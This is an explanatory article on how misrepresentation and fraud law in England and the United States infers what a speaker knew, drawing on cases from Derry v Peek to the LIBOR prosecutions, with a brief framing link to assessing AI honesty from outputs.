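# How Misrepresentation and Fraud Law Decides What a Speaker Knew, and What This Implies for Judging AI Honesty by Outputs

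## Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation, and what each requires of the speaker's mind

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact, or of the speaker's own opinion or intention, on which someone else relies. English and American law classify misrepresentations by the speaker's state of mind. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly". A misrepresentation is negligent if the speaker believed the statement but took too little care over it, and innocent if the speaker believed it and took proper care. English lawyers call the civil claim for fraudulent misrepresentation deceit, while American courts usually call it fraud.

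Because nobody can observe a belief, a court deciding whether a speaker committed fraud works from what the speaker said, did and had the means of knowing. People who assess the honesty of AI systems are in a similar position, since they often have little to go on besides the systems' outputs.

### One false statement, three states of mind

Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a building has 10,000 square feet of floor space. The buyer pays on the strength of that figure, and the true one turns out to be 9,000. (Both figures are invented.)

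In the first version, the seller had a surveyor's report giving 9,000 and lied. The buyer can sue for deceit and recover damages, which can be large because a deceiver is liable for all the actual damage, as the court held in *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996). The buyer may also rescind the contract, so that each side hands back what it received.

Now suppose the seller believed the figure, but had added it up from an old plan and counted a stairwell twice. The buyer can't sue for deceit, because the seller was only careless. The buyer can still rescind if the sale can be undone, but can get damages only if the seller owed a duty of care. In *Florenzano v. Olson* (1986), the Minnesota Supreme Court limited that duty to people who supply information in the course of their work, or to guide others in a transaction in which the speaker has money at stake. The second category includes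 a seller of a building. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 helps the buyer further by requiring the seller to prove reasonable grounds for the belief.

Finally, suppose the seller hired a competent surveyor, who mismeasured. The buyer can generally still rescind the contract because the statement was false, even though no one was at fault, but can't recover tort damages. In Minnesota, a careful mistake made in good faith creates no liability for misrepresentation, and the court said that speakers do not guarantee the truth of everything they say.

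### *Derry v Peek*

The modern distinction between the lying seller and the careless one dates from the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v. Peek* (1889). A special Act of Parliament in 1882 allowed the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company to run its carriages by animal power and, with the consent of the Board of Trade, the government department that supervised tramways, by steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. It stated that the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses", and did not mention the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board later refused its consent except on certain portions of the tramways, and the company went into liquidation.

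Peek first sought to rescind his purchase. He then dropped that claim, along with the company as a defendant, and sought damages for deceit from five directors personally. This change made the directors' beliefs relevant. Lord Herschell explained that a buyer who wants rescission need prove only the misrepresentation, however blameless the person who made it, while a plaintiff in deceit must prove something more.

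All five directors gave evidence. Wilde, a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company, knew that the Act required the Board's consent. He thought the Board had practically given it, since plans mentioning steam had gone before it without objection. Pethick thought the Board had no more right to refuse than it would with a railway. Moore had gathered from the company's solicitors that everything was in order for steam. Wakefield presumed that consent would follow the Act, and it never occurred to him to mention it. Derry, whose evidence was somewhat confused, also knew of the requirement, but he took consent as a matter of course and did not think about it when the prospectus went out. The trial judge, Stirling J., watched the directors testify and believed them, although he had reason to be suspicious of all but Wilde, because the other four had improperly taken money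 from the company's promoters.

The Court of Appeal still held the directors liable. Its judges thought it was enough that the statement was false and the directors had no reasonable grounds for believing it. One of the judges, Cotton L.J., treated a statement made "without care whether it is true or false" as equivalent to one made without reasonable grounds.

Lord Herschell answered that these are different kinds of carelessness. A man who does not care whether his statement is true has no real belief in it, while a man who formed his belief carelessly still has the belief. Reviewing a century of cases, Herschell found no suggestion before 1867 that an unreasonable belief could amount to fraud, and another judge had disputed that suggestion in the case where it first appeared. He then said a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false representation knowing it was false, without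 believing it was true, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded the third form as an instance of the second, and he thought one rule probably covered all three: a false statement is fraudulent unless the speaker honestly believes it.

A speaker who honestly but unreasonably believes a false statement does not commit fraud, although the unreasonableness of a claimed belief may be evidence that the speaker never held it. The directors were wrong about the law, since the Board had complete discretion to refuse, but Herschell thought that reasonable men in their position might well have believed what they said they believed. He pointed out that General Hutchinson, who reported to the Board on the tramways and obviously knew the Act, had made the same slip of language.

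The judges agreed on the result but less so on the facts. Lord Bramwell said the directors certainly knew that the right to use steam was conditional, and so in a sense knew that their statement was untrue. He acquitted them because a person can know a fact without having it in mind when speaking, or can have it in mind without seeing any use in mentioning it. Lord FitzGerald thought the statement substantially true as a businessman would read it. Lord Halsbury was "not altogether satisfied" and would have liked to hear from whoever drafted the prospectus. The American treatise writers Prosser and Keeton, whom the Nebraska Supreme Court quotes at length in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), called the House of Lords' view of the evidence "extremely charitable". The rule does not depend on whether that criticism is right. Herschell reached the rule with some reluctance. He thought people who issue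 prospectuses ought to take care that they are accurate, but that if carelessness was to make them liable, Parliament should say so openly, rather than judges stretching the word "fraud" to cover it.

### Section 526 of the Restatement

Many American discussions of scienter start from a formula of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes "restatements" of the law. A restatement binds no court until the court adopts it. Section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) has three limbs, which the Minnesota Supreme Court quoted in full. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker

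- (a) knows or believes that the truth is different from what he says,
- (b) is less sure of the statement than his words claim or suggest, or
- (c) knows that he lacks the grounds for it that his words claim or suggest.

A volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* now also covers fraud, and the new series will replace the Second Restatement when complete.

Limb (a) covers the ordinary lie. Limbs (b) and (c) cover speakers who do not know that their statement is false, because a flat assertion also makes implied claims about the speaker. A seller who says "the building has 10,000 square feet" implies that he is reasonably sure of the figure and has some basis for it. He can know that those implied claims are false without knowing the building's actual size.

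Suppose a seller thinks a figure is only 60 per cent likely to be right but states it without qualification. Limb (b) applies because, although he leans towards believing the figure, he lacks the confidence his words imply. Another seller says he measured the building when he copied the number from an old brochure. Even if he is sure of the number, limb (c) applies because he knows he never measured anything. The first seller could have avoided the problem by disclosing his doubt, and the second by naming the brochure. Neither is liable if the figure turns out to be correct, since the buyer must still prove a false statement and a loss.

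The D.C. Circuit applied this reasoning in *Sovereign Pocohontas Co. v. Bond* (1941), decades before section 526. Two officers of a company allegedly told a creditor that the company had earned over $3,000 in the preceding year and about $800 in the latest quarter. It had in fact lost about $2,700 over the year and $86 over the quarter. There was no evidence that the officers kept or examined the books, or knew whether the company was making money. The trial court directed a verdict for the officers, but the appeal court reversed it on two grounds. A jury could infer that the officers spoke in reckless disregard of the truth. It could also find that they lied about a "subjective fact", namely what they knew. If they had said that they were "informed and believe" that the company was profitable, the creditor would probably not have relied on them.

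American law may extend fraud somewhat further than Lord Herschell did. The D.C. Circuit quoted with approval an older New York decision under which a speaker who falsely claims personal knowledge commits fraud "even if he believes it to be true". Under Herschell's test, honest belief in the statement is a defence. The two rules can be reconciled by treating "I know this" as a separate false statement, but English judges had already disagreed about doing so. In *Haycraft v. Creasy*, which Herschell reviewed, a man had vouched "of my own knowledge" for a woman's credit. Lord Kenyon thought this fraudulent because the man did not have the knowledge he claimed. His colleagues read the words as a strong expression of opinion, found that the man honestly believed it, and held him not liable.

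*Florenzano* is a borderline case between limb (c) and plain carelessness. In 1973 an insurance agent, Frederick Olson, advised a nurse, Judie Florenzano, to withdraw completely from the federal social security system, telling her and her husband that they would be "fools" to do anything else. He had "some knowledge" of the system from informal sales training, and he checked nothing. His reasoning was correct for retirement pensions, on certain assumptions, but wrong for disability benefits. Four years later, Florenzano became totally disabled by multiple sclerosis. Olson had scienter if he realised that his training was too thin to support such firm advice, but he was at most negligent if he thought it was good enough.

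Florenzano's recovery depended on the classification. The jury put her loss at $187,281.31 but found her 62.5 per cent negligent. The trial court compared her fault with Olson's, as courts do in negligence cases, and entered judgment for him. Florenzano argued that her carelessness should not count against her in a claim for intentional wrongdoing. An intermediate court ordered a new trial, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that decision.

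### Knowledge, reliance and motive

Scienter concerns what the speaker believed about the statement, or about his own grounds for making it. Deceit also requires that he intended someone to act on the statement. A seller who invents a floor area while telling a story at dinner knows that the figure is false, but he does not intend anyone to buy a building because of it. His reason for wanting someone to act does not affect liability. A seller who inflates the area to pay for a relative's operation is as liable as one who does it to buy a yacht. Lord Herschell took this rule from a line of older cases, including *Polhill v. Walter*, where the jury cleared the defendant of any corrupt motive but the court held him liable because he knew his representation was untrue. Prosser and Keeton add that motive can matter to punitive damages, the extra sum an American court may award to punish.

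The phrase "intent to deceive" conflates these things, and in one Nebraska case that confusion led to a new trial. In 1984, Don Nielsen was looking over a house in West Point when he noticed a sump pump in the basement. He asked the owner, Orlene Adams, whether there had been water anywhere else in the basement, and she replied, "Absolutely not." He bought the house, and about a month after he moved in, spring rain flooded the basement. Behind the panelling, the wall studs had rotted from years of leaks. Adams admitted concealing earlier leakage but said she believed the problem had been corrected. The trial judge told the jury that Nielsen had to prove that she knew her statement was false or was reckless about its truth and, as a separate item, that she intended to deceive him or was reckless. The jury found for Adams. The Nebraska Supreme Court ordered a new trial because jurors could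 have taken the second item to require something more than knowledge or recklessness, which the law does not.

To reach that result, the Nebraska court had to deal with its own awkward precedent, *Maser v. Lind* (1967), which had declared proof of scienter "unnecessary" and allowed a claim even for a statement made innocently and with honest belief. The Arkansas Supreme Court also used broad language in *Fausett & Company, Inc. v. Bullard* (1950), which describes as fraudulent a speaker who either knows a statement to be false "or else, not knowing, asserts" it to be true. Those words could be read to cover only a speaker who is aware of his own ignorance, or anyone who is mistaken.

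In 1986 the Nebraska judges conceded that they "may have been wrong" in how they had stated the rule. They now required that the speaker either knew the representation was false or made it "recklessly without knowledge of its truth and as a positive assertion". But near the end of the opinion, the court says that a defendant avoids liability by proving a reasonable basis for belief, and that scienter can exist in someone unaware of the deception. It also says *Maser* was correct in suggesting that a plaintiff need not prove scienter. Those passages would suit a negligence rule better than a fraud rule. The Nebraska Supreme Court has kept the list of elements, with the same requirement of knowledge or recklessness, in *Nathan v. McDermott* (2020), which lists negligent misrepresentation as a separate claim, and in *Sebade v. Sebade* (2025).

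### How sure the court must be

The plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence leaves a court unable to say whether the directors in *Derry* were honest, Peek loses. The law has three standards for how sure the court must be. On the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a more demanding standard, though courts have not agreed on a percentage for it. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the most demanding and applies to criminal prosecutions, including those for fraud.

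The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence in each of 100 disputes makes it 60 per cent likely that the seller knew the true floor area, and that this estimate is accurate. On the balance of probabilities, every buyer wins, and 40 honest sellers are wrongly found to have committed fraud. Under a standard that 60 per cent does not meet, every seller wins, and 60 cheated buyers recover nothing. Raising the standard shifts the harm of wrong findings from sellers to buyers without improving the evidence.

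English courts try deceit on the balance of probabilities, like other civil claims. Some American jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence in civil fraud cases because, according to the *Addington* opinion, a mistaken finding harms the defendant's reputation as well as costing money. In the litigation that led to the Oregon Supreme Court's *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981), the trial judge applied that standard to a bank's claim against its accountants. He described their conduct as "on the very edge of fraud" but found that the bank had not proved an intent to defraud. Nebraska requires only a preponderance of the evidence. So do federal courts in securities fraud cases, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) notes in confirming that preponderance is the default in American civil litigation.

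It is uncertain how much the choice of standard of proof affects jurors' decisions. The *Addington* court knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and it suspected that they understand the middle one least.

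## Settling what the speaker claimed: facts, opinions and intentions

A court cannot decide whether a speaker knew a claim was false until it has settled what the claim was. A seller who says "the building has 10,000 square feet" makes a claim about the building, which a surveyor can check. If he says "I think it has about 10,000" or "I'm only selling because I'm moving abroad", he makes a claim mainly about himself. To show that either of these claims is false, the buyer has to establish that the seller thought something else or had another reason for selling.

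### Stated purposes: *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*

*Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a Court of Appeal decision, is the classic English authority for treating a state of mind as a fact. A company's directors issued a circular asking the public to lend it money. They said the loan would pay for completing alterations to the company's buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. Edgington lent money, made a loss and sued the directors for deceit.

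The directors argued that they had only stated an intention, and that failing to carry out an intention does not make anyone a liar. The judges held that the statement of intention was also a statement of fact, because the directors either had that intention when they issued the circular or did not. Lord Justice Bowen said that what a person is thinking is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he admitted that it is very difficult to prove.

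All three judges concluded from the company's debts that the directors had wanted the money to pay existing creditors. When the board adopted the circular, with all the defendants present, the company owed £5,000 to its bankers, £5,000 to another lender and large sums to tradesmen. It also had to pay £3,500 in instalments on a £21,500 mortgage, or the mortgage lender would demand the whole sum. In cross-examination the directors hardly denied knowing that much of the new loan would go to creditors. Lord Justice Cotton accepted that they expected the company to do well, since they had lent it their own money. This did not help them, because the false claim was about what the loan was for, not whether the company could repay it.

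Bowen thought the same circular also gave two false impressions about the company's mortgages, but he would not hold the directors liable for those, because Edgington had not proved that they were dishonest. A director can easily be mistaken about the terms of a mortgage but is much less likely to be mistaken about why he is borrowing, so proof that he misstated his purpose is strong evidence that he knew he was misstating it. Lord Justice Fry found that the directors did know the stated purpose was false, but Bowen would still say only that they stated it so recklessly that the law treated it as fraud.

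The wording of the circular also mattered. Bowen said Edgington would have had no case if the directors had merely suggested possible uses for part of the money.

### Sincere opinions that turn out to be wrong

An opinion is harder to classify than a stated purpose because it concerns something outside the speaker's mind, so it can be sincere and still be wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, sold shares to the public using a registration statement, the disclosure document that American law requires. In it the company said "we believe" that its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken illegal kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension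 funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not require proof of an intent to deceive. They did not dispute that Omnicare sincerely held the opinion, but argued that "we believe we are obeying the law" also means "we are obeying the law", and that this was false.

Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected the argument with the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor launched a sharper set a month ago, her statement is untrue, even if she does not know about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement remains true, because she does believe it and has allowed that she might be wrong.

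The executive can still make a false statement of fact while giving an opinion. If she says she believes her televisions are the sharpest but knows they come second, she misstates her own belief. If she says she believes it "because we use a patented technology" and the company has no such technology, she misstates a fact about the company. But if she thinks she is lying and her televisions turn out to be the sharpest, section 11 does not make the company liable. The Court reasoned that an accidentally correct statement is unlikely to hurt anyone.

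An opinion can also mislead because of what the speaker leaves out about its basis. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal filing expect the company to have made a serious legal inquiry. The sentence could mislead them if the company never consulted a lawyer, acted against its lawyers' advice, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. But the company need not disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company could leave out the junior lawyer's doubt, even if he later proved to be right. Readers also infer more from a precise opinion than from a vague one. An executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse implies a closer check than one who says she believes there are enough to meet demand.

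The Court found the same idea in the common law, quoting an 1884 English judgment, also by Bowen. Bowen said that when the side that knows the facts better gives an opinion, it implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. Section 526 of the Restatement rests on a similar inference, but under it a speaker commits fraud only if he knows that he lacks the grounds he has implied.

The pension funds therefore lost on their main argument but kept a narrower one. To win on an omission, an investor has to identify particular facts about what the company did or didn't investigate or know, and show that leaving them out made the opinion misleading in context. The funds alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the funds' complaint met this standard.

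### How banks set LIBOR

Omnicare had labelled its opinion with the words "we believe". In the prosecutions over LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, the disputed statements were bare numbers, and English and American courts disagreed about what a bank claimed by submitting them.

LIBOR was meant to show what it cost large banks to borrow from one another. It was published every business day, and contracts worth more than $300 trillion referred to it. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) describes how the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, produced it. The association chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 for the US dollar. Shortly after 11 a.m., each bank submitted "the rate at which it could borrow funds" if it asked for and accepted offers from other banks "in reasonable market size", giving a separate rate for each loan length from overnight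 to a year. For each dollar rate, the association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and published the average of the other eight.

The question was hypothetical, and a bank had usually not just taken out a loan of the relevant kind, so the employee submitting the rate estimated it from recent borrowing, prices in related markets and brokers' predictions. The association deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined, and larger loans often cost more. An honest employee could easily reach several plausible figures, but had to submit one.

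Many of the banks on the panel stood to gain or lose money depending on the published rate. In an interest rate swap, for example, one party pays the other a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum, which neither party hands over, and receives a floating rate such as LIBOR in return. The party receiving LIBOR gains when the published rate rises.

*United States v. Connolly* (2022), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gives an example from November 2005. Matthew Connolly supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York. They were due to receive payments based on one-month dollar LIBOR on about $15 billion. Connolly emailed Michael Curtler, who was making the bank's submission in London, that "we would prefer it higher". Curtler had expected to submit about 4.29 per cent, but he submitted 4.295 and told Connolly that he had done so for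 him.

Deutsche Bank's figure was among the middle eight, and the other seven were all 4.29. The published rate was therefore

(7 × 4.29 + 4.295) ÷ 8 = 4.290625,

which rounds to 4.29063 per cent. If Curtler had submitted 4.29, it would have been 4.29 exactly. He had raised the bank's figure by half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and the averaging reduced the effect to a sixteenth of a basis point. On $15 billion for one month, that comes to roughly $7,800, which the parties on the other side of the trades lost.

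Discarding the extreme figures did not stop an extreme submission from moving the published rate. If Curtler had submitted 5 per cent (an invented figure), the agent would have discarded it, but the lowest of the four figures previously discarded as too high would then have moved into the middle eight. That figure must have been at least 4.295, so the published rate would have risen by at least as much. But people would have noticed a wild figure. Curtler testified that he and his colleague James King typically moved the rate by only half a basis point because they did not want the change to be obvious.

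### The American test: could the bank have borrowed at that rate?

In 2018 a New York jury convicted Connolly and Gavin Black, a derivatives trader in the bank's London office, of wire fraud and conspiracy. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, held that the submissions could be false even if the bank could have borrowed at the submitted rates. In her view the jury could ask whether the submissions were "honestly held estimates".

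The Second Circuit disagreed and ordered acquittals. The association had asked at what rate the bank "could" borrow, so a submission, "irrespective of its motivation", was not false if the bank could "request, be offered, and accept" that rate. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted, but had no evidence of that.

Prosecutors had instead told the jury that there was one true rate each day, which came from a spreadsheet called the pricer, and that Curtler and King falsified it when traders asked them to. Their own witnesses undermined this account. King said that he adjusted the spreadsheet by hand even when no trader had asked. He also consulted five brokers, and some days he followed the pricer, some days he followed a broker, and some days he chose a rate in the middle. He agreed that the bank might pay one rate to borrow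 $500 million and another to borrow $1 billion, and that the association's instructions didn't specify which to submit.

The submissions behind Connolly's wire fraud convictions did not persuade the court either. On Sunday 12 August 2007 he asked for one-month LIBOR "as low as possible" over the next few days. The next day Deutsche Bank submitted 5.55 per cent, five basis points below any other bank. But it had submitted the same rate on the previous business day, when there was no evidence of any request. On 15 August it submitted 5.53 per cent, although King had told Connolly that the rate looked like 5.57. The court noted that every bank on the panel had lowered its figure since the 13th, and that nobody had shown that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at 5.53.

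Curtler, King and a third cooperating witness all testified that they knew it was wrong to favour the bank's traders. The judges accepted that the defendants may have "violated any reasonable notion of fairness", but held that the wire fraud statute does not punish unfairness without deception. They also rejected an argument that each submission implied that no trader had influenced it and was therefore a half-truth. The association's instructions forbade banks to consult one another's submissions but did not mention a bank's own traders.

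The court's opinion is weakest on the government's argument that the submissions were opinions the submitters did not honestly hold. The court answered that no witness had testified that the bank couldn't borrow at those rates. That is a good answer if the submitted number was a claim about the bank's access to loans. But if it was a claim about Curtler's estimate, the relevant evidence was that he thought the rate was 4.29 and submitted a different one. The judges were not entirely consistent on this point. When they discussed the August submissions, they asked whether the bank "did not reasonably believe" that it could have borrowed at the submitted rate, which is partly a question about belief.

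In *second circuit nixes traders convictions* (2022), the law firm Arnold & Porter attributes the result to the word "could", which allowed for a range of answers. On that reading, the decision might not protect someone who answers a differently worded question insincerely. The firm adds that American prosecutors and the securities regulator often bring cases over opinions the speaker did not honestly hold. According to Savarese, Anders and colleagues, in *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions*, the Department of Justice used its theory in the LIBOR cases to extract billions of dollars in penalties from banks before the courts could test it.

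### The English test: was the figure the submitter's genuine opinion?

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In 2015 an English jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, which means agreeing with others to cause someone loss dishonestly. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. In 2019 another jury convicted Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. After the American decision, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent both cases back to the Court of Appeal, which upheld the convictions. Both men then appealed to the UK Supreme Court.

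Lord Leggatt held, and the other four judges agreed, that a submission was a statement of opinion. A person who submitted 4.295 per cent represented that this was his opinion of the rate at which the bank could borrow. If it wasn't, the submission was false, and he knew that because he knew his own opinion. Hayes's lawyers had argued for something like the American test before his trial, but by 2025 they accepted that it was not English law.

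Leggatt objected that under the American test, taken literally, nobody could prove that an inflated rate was false. A bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so an inflated rate is always one that it "could request, be offered, and accept". A rate that was too low could in theory be false, but if nobody was trading that kind of loan at 11 a.m., a prosecutor would find it practically impossible to prove beyond reasonable doubt that no lender would have offered it.

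The Second Circuit had anticipated part of this objection by distinguishing the varying rates that Deutsche Bank would ask for and accept from "inflated" rates at which it could borrow only "to its obvious detriment". Under that distinction, a submission of 8 per cent in a 4.29 per cent market could presumably be false. The objection still applies to the conduct in these cases, because Curtler usually moved the rate by half a basis point, and rates on real loans varied by more than that.

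The English test has its own difficulty with ranges. Hayes admitted asking people to submit high or low figures, but said he only wanted them to choose among figures that were all valid. In interviews with the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecuted him, he gave the example of a morning when a bank might be able to borrow at anything from 121 to 125. If the submitter had a choice between 123 and 124, Hayes wanted him to pick the one that helped. He said he never asked for an absurd figure.

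In 2024 the Court of Appeal had rejected the idea of a range, reasoning that a bank offered loans at 2.50 and 2.53 per cent would take the cheaper one, so 2.50 was the only correct answer. Leggatt agreed that a bank with both offers would do this, but submitters rarely had actual offers. A submitter might honestly think only that the bank would have had to pay between 2.50 and 2.53, and in that case choosing 2.50 would be "irrational optimism".

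Under the English test, the Deutsche Bank example therefore depends on what Curtler thought. His submission was false if he believed that the bank's rate was 4.29 and that 4.295 was wrong, but not if he thought that both figures were equally good answers. His message that the rate was "looking like 29" supports the first account. His testimony that he would have told the FBI that a range of numbers "could be reasonably used as a correct LIBOR rate" supports the second.

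### Why the convictions fell

The UK Supreme Court adopted the test less favourable to traders, but it quashed both convictions because the trial judges had asked the jury the wrong question about motive.

Mr Justice Cooke, who tried Hayes, told the jury that a submission could not be a genuine assessment if the submitter had taken the bank's trading advantage into account at all. He said this was a matter of law and applied even if the submitter would have given the same figure anyway. Leggatt tested the direction by imagining a submitter whose best estimate is 2.53 per cent, and who considers which figure would help the traders but then submits 2.53. Leggatt found it hard to see why that figure would be false.

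Cooke's direction treated a motive for lying as if it were a lie. Hayes's wish to profit gave him a motive to have submitters misstate their opinions, and the jury could treat it as evidence that he had agreed to this. But the jury could also have believed, or been unable to rule out, that he wanted submitters only to choose among figures they thought equally good. Because Hayes admitted the motive, the direction decided this point against him and left the jury to decide only whether he had acted dishonestly. Cooke added to the problem by repeatedly calling a proper submission an "honest assessment". Jurors who had heard that Hayes's submissions were not "honest" in that sense might have thought the question of dishonesty was already settled.

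Cooke had also treated the meaning of the LIBOR question as something for a judge to decide. Judges do decide what a contract requires, but Leggatt said that the issue in a fraud case is how the defendant understood the question and how he thought others would understand his answer. He relied on *R v Adams*, in which a car-hire form asked in a single question whether the customer had been convicted of a motoring offence in the past five years, had ever been disqualified from driving, or was facing prosecution. Adams ticked "No". He had no recent conviction but had once been disqualified, and he said he had answered the question as a whole truthfully. The trial judge ruled on what the form meant, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have decided whether Adams had made a false representation.

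Traders were still not entitled to influence the rates. Leggatt compared them to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves 75 to 80 marks and awards 80 because the parents have promised money. Nobody would accept that, even if the teacher sincerely thought 80 was fair. In Palombo's case, the EURIBOR rules were a contract under Belgian law, and the court agreed that they forbade banks to consider their own profits. But a bank that breaks such a rule has not necessarily lied about its opinion. A submitter who knew the rule would find it hard to claim that he thought a profit-driven figure was a truthful answer, but the prosecution did not suggest that Palombo had ever read the rules. His judge had also told the jury that considering commercial interests was contrary to "the law of England and Wales", which made a breach of a Belgian contract sound like a crime.

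Leggatt said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man, and much of the evidence against Hayes came from his own interviews. The court quashed the convictions because it could not be sure that such a jury would have convicted them.

The Court of Appeal has since quashed six more convictions. The SFO prosecuted 20 people over the two rates between 2013 and 2019. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. On 7 October 2026 the court quashed the other five jury convictions. The CCRC (2026), which had referred them, had found no factors that distinguished them from the cases of Hayes and Palombo. Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Bittar argued that he had entered his plea on the wrong legal basis (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City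 trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). The court said it would give its reasons later.

### What each test costs

The table applies the two tests to four submitters on a day when lenders would have offered loans to their bank at rates from 2.50 to 2.53 per cent. The examples are invented.

| What the submitter does | American test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks 2.53 is the best estimate, checks what would help the traders, and submits 2.53 | Not false | Not false |
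| Thinks 2.50 to 2.53 are all equally good answers, and submits 2.53 to help the traders | Not false | Not false |
| Thinks 2.50 is right and 2.53 is wrong, and submits 2.53 to help the traders | Not false | False |
| Thinks 2.50 is right, and submits 2.60 to help the traders | Not false on a literal reading of "could"; probably false if the test excludes rates to the bank's obvious detriment | False |

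Under Cooke's direction, none of the four submissions would have been genuine.

Under the American test, a court does not have to decide what the submitter thought, but it does have to work out what rates were available, which may be impossible if nobody was lending. It also has to clear the third submitter, even though he gave an answer he thought was wrong. Emails showing why he gave it do not help to prove that it was false. The test excuses more answers like his when the question is looser.

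A court applying the English test can hold the third submitter liable, but it must first distinguish him from the second. They submit the same figure on the same day for the same reason, and differ only in what they believe about the alternatives. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that belief beyond reasonable doubt. Without a message like "looking like 29", or a witness who discussed the figure with the submitter, it may have little evidence except the motive, which both men share.

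Rule-makers can reduce both problems by regulating how people arrive at a figure. In 2013 the British Bankers' Association adopted a code that barred people outside the rate-setting process from contacting submitters to influence the rate, including to benefit trading positions. An investigator could prove a breach of that rule from an email like Connolly's, without finding out what rate the bank could have obtained or what Curtler believed.

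## Inferring what a speaker knew from circumstances

Defendants seldom admit lying or leave a message like Curtler's "looking like 29", so courts usually infer what a speaker knew from circumstantial evidence, such as a report he had received, a reason to lie or an attempt to hide something. American statutes on debtors who move property out of their creditors' reach list such signs. No single sign proves a lie, because an honest speaker can have received the same report or had the same reason to lie. A sign's weight depends on how much more often it accompanies a lie than an honest mistake.

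### Contrary reports and access to the facts

The most direct evidence is usually a report that contradicted the statement and reached the speaker before he made it. In September 2025 a federal court let investors pursue a fraud claim against Shoals, which makes electrical equipment for solar farms. According to Skadden's *Inside the Courts* (2025), the share price fell from $40 to less than $8 after the company disclosed a defect and possible warranty claims. The investors pointed to large share sales around the time the company learned of the defects, and the court held that they had alleged enough to support scienter.

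A speaker who received bad news may have disbelieved it or thought he could solve the problem. Sidley's *Securities Litigation Against Life Sciences Companies*, a survey by a law firm that defends such companies, found many 2025 rulings that investors cannot establish scienter just by showing that executives knew about a problem with a drug or its sales. The investors also had to show that the executives knew nobody could fix it. That requirement makes sense if the executives had predicted success, but less sense if they had denied that any problem existed, since they would know the denial was false even if they expected to fix the problem.

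Federal appeals courts disagree about whether investors who sue can rely on an internal report if they know it existed but not what was in it. Grundfest (2024) counted five circuits that require investors to detail the report's contents and two that do not. He (in *Brief of Professor Joseph A. Grundfest as Amicus Curiae*) was supporting the chip-maker Nvidia, which wanted the Supreme Court to impose the stricter rule. The Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question (Washington Legal Foundation, *Takeaways from the Supreme Court's Recent Decision to DIG Two Securities Cases*, 2025).

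The investors in that case had also hired a consulting firm to estimate how much of Nvidia's revenue was related to cryptocurrency. Grundfest objected that the firm never claimed to have seen non-public information about the company. Even an accurate estimate would be better evidence that Nvidia's statements were false than of what its executives had read.

When a plaintiff can't show that the facts reached the speaker, he may instead show that the speaker could have looked them up. In the House of Lords, Lord Herschell called the speaker's means of knowledge a "most weighty" matter, but said that it is very different from knowledge itself. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has likewise held that access to contrary information is not enough to prove scienter in a securities case, according to a digest of rulings on Mondaq, a website that republishes lawyers' articles. Some courts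 infer knowledge more readily if the fact concerns a company's main business, which its senior executives presumably follow closely.

Someone with access to information may not have looked at it, or may have looked and missed the problem. Either explanation is more credible if another person with similar access and no reason to lie made the same mistake. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) reports that when investors accused the accounting firm Ernst & Young of knowing about a client's fraud, it helped the firm that the next auditor had also approved the client's accounts. General Hutchinson's slip of language helped the directors in *Derry v Peek* in the same way.

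### Motive and concealment

Four of the directors in *Derry v Peek* took money from the company's promoters, which gave them a reason to publish whatever the promoters wanted. But Lord Herschell noted that Wilde, who had taken nothing, had approved the same sentence about steam. If a director without that motive thought the sentence was accurate, the others could have thought so too.

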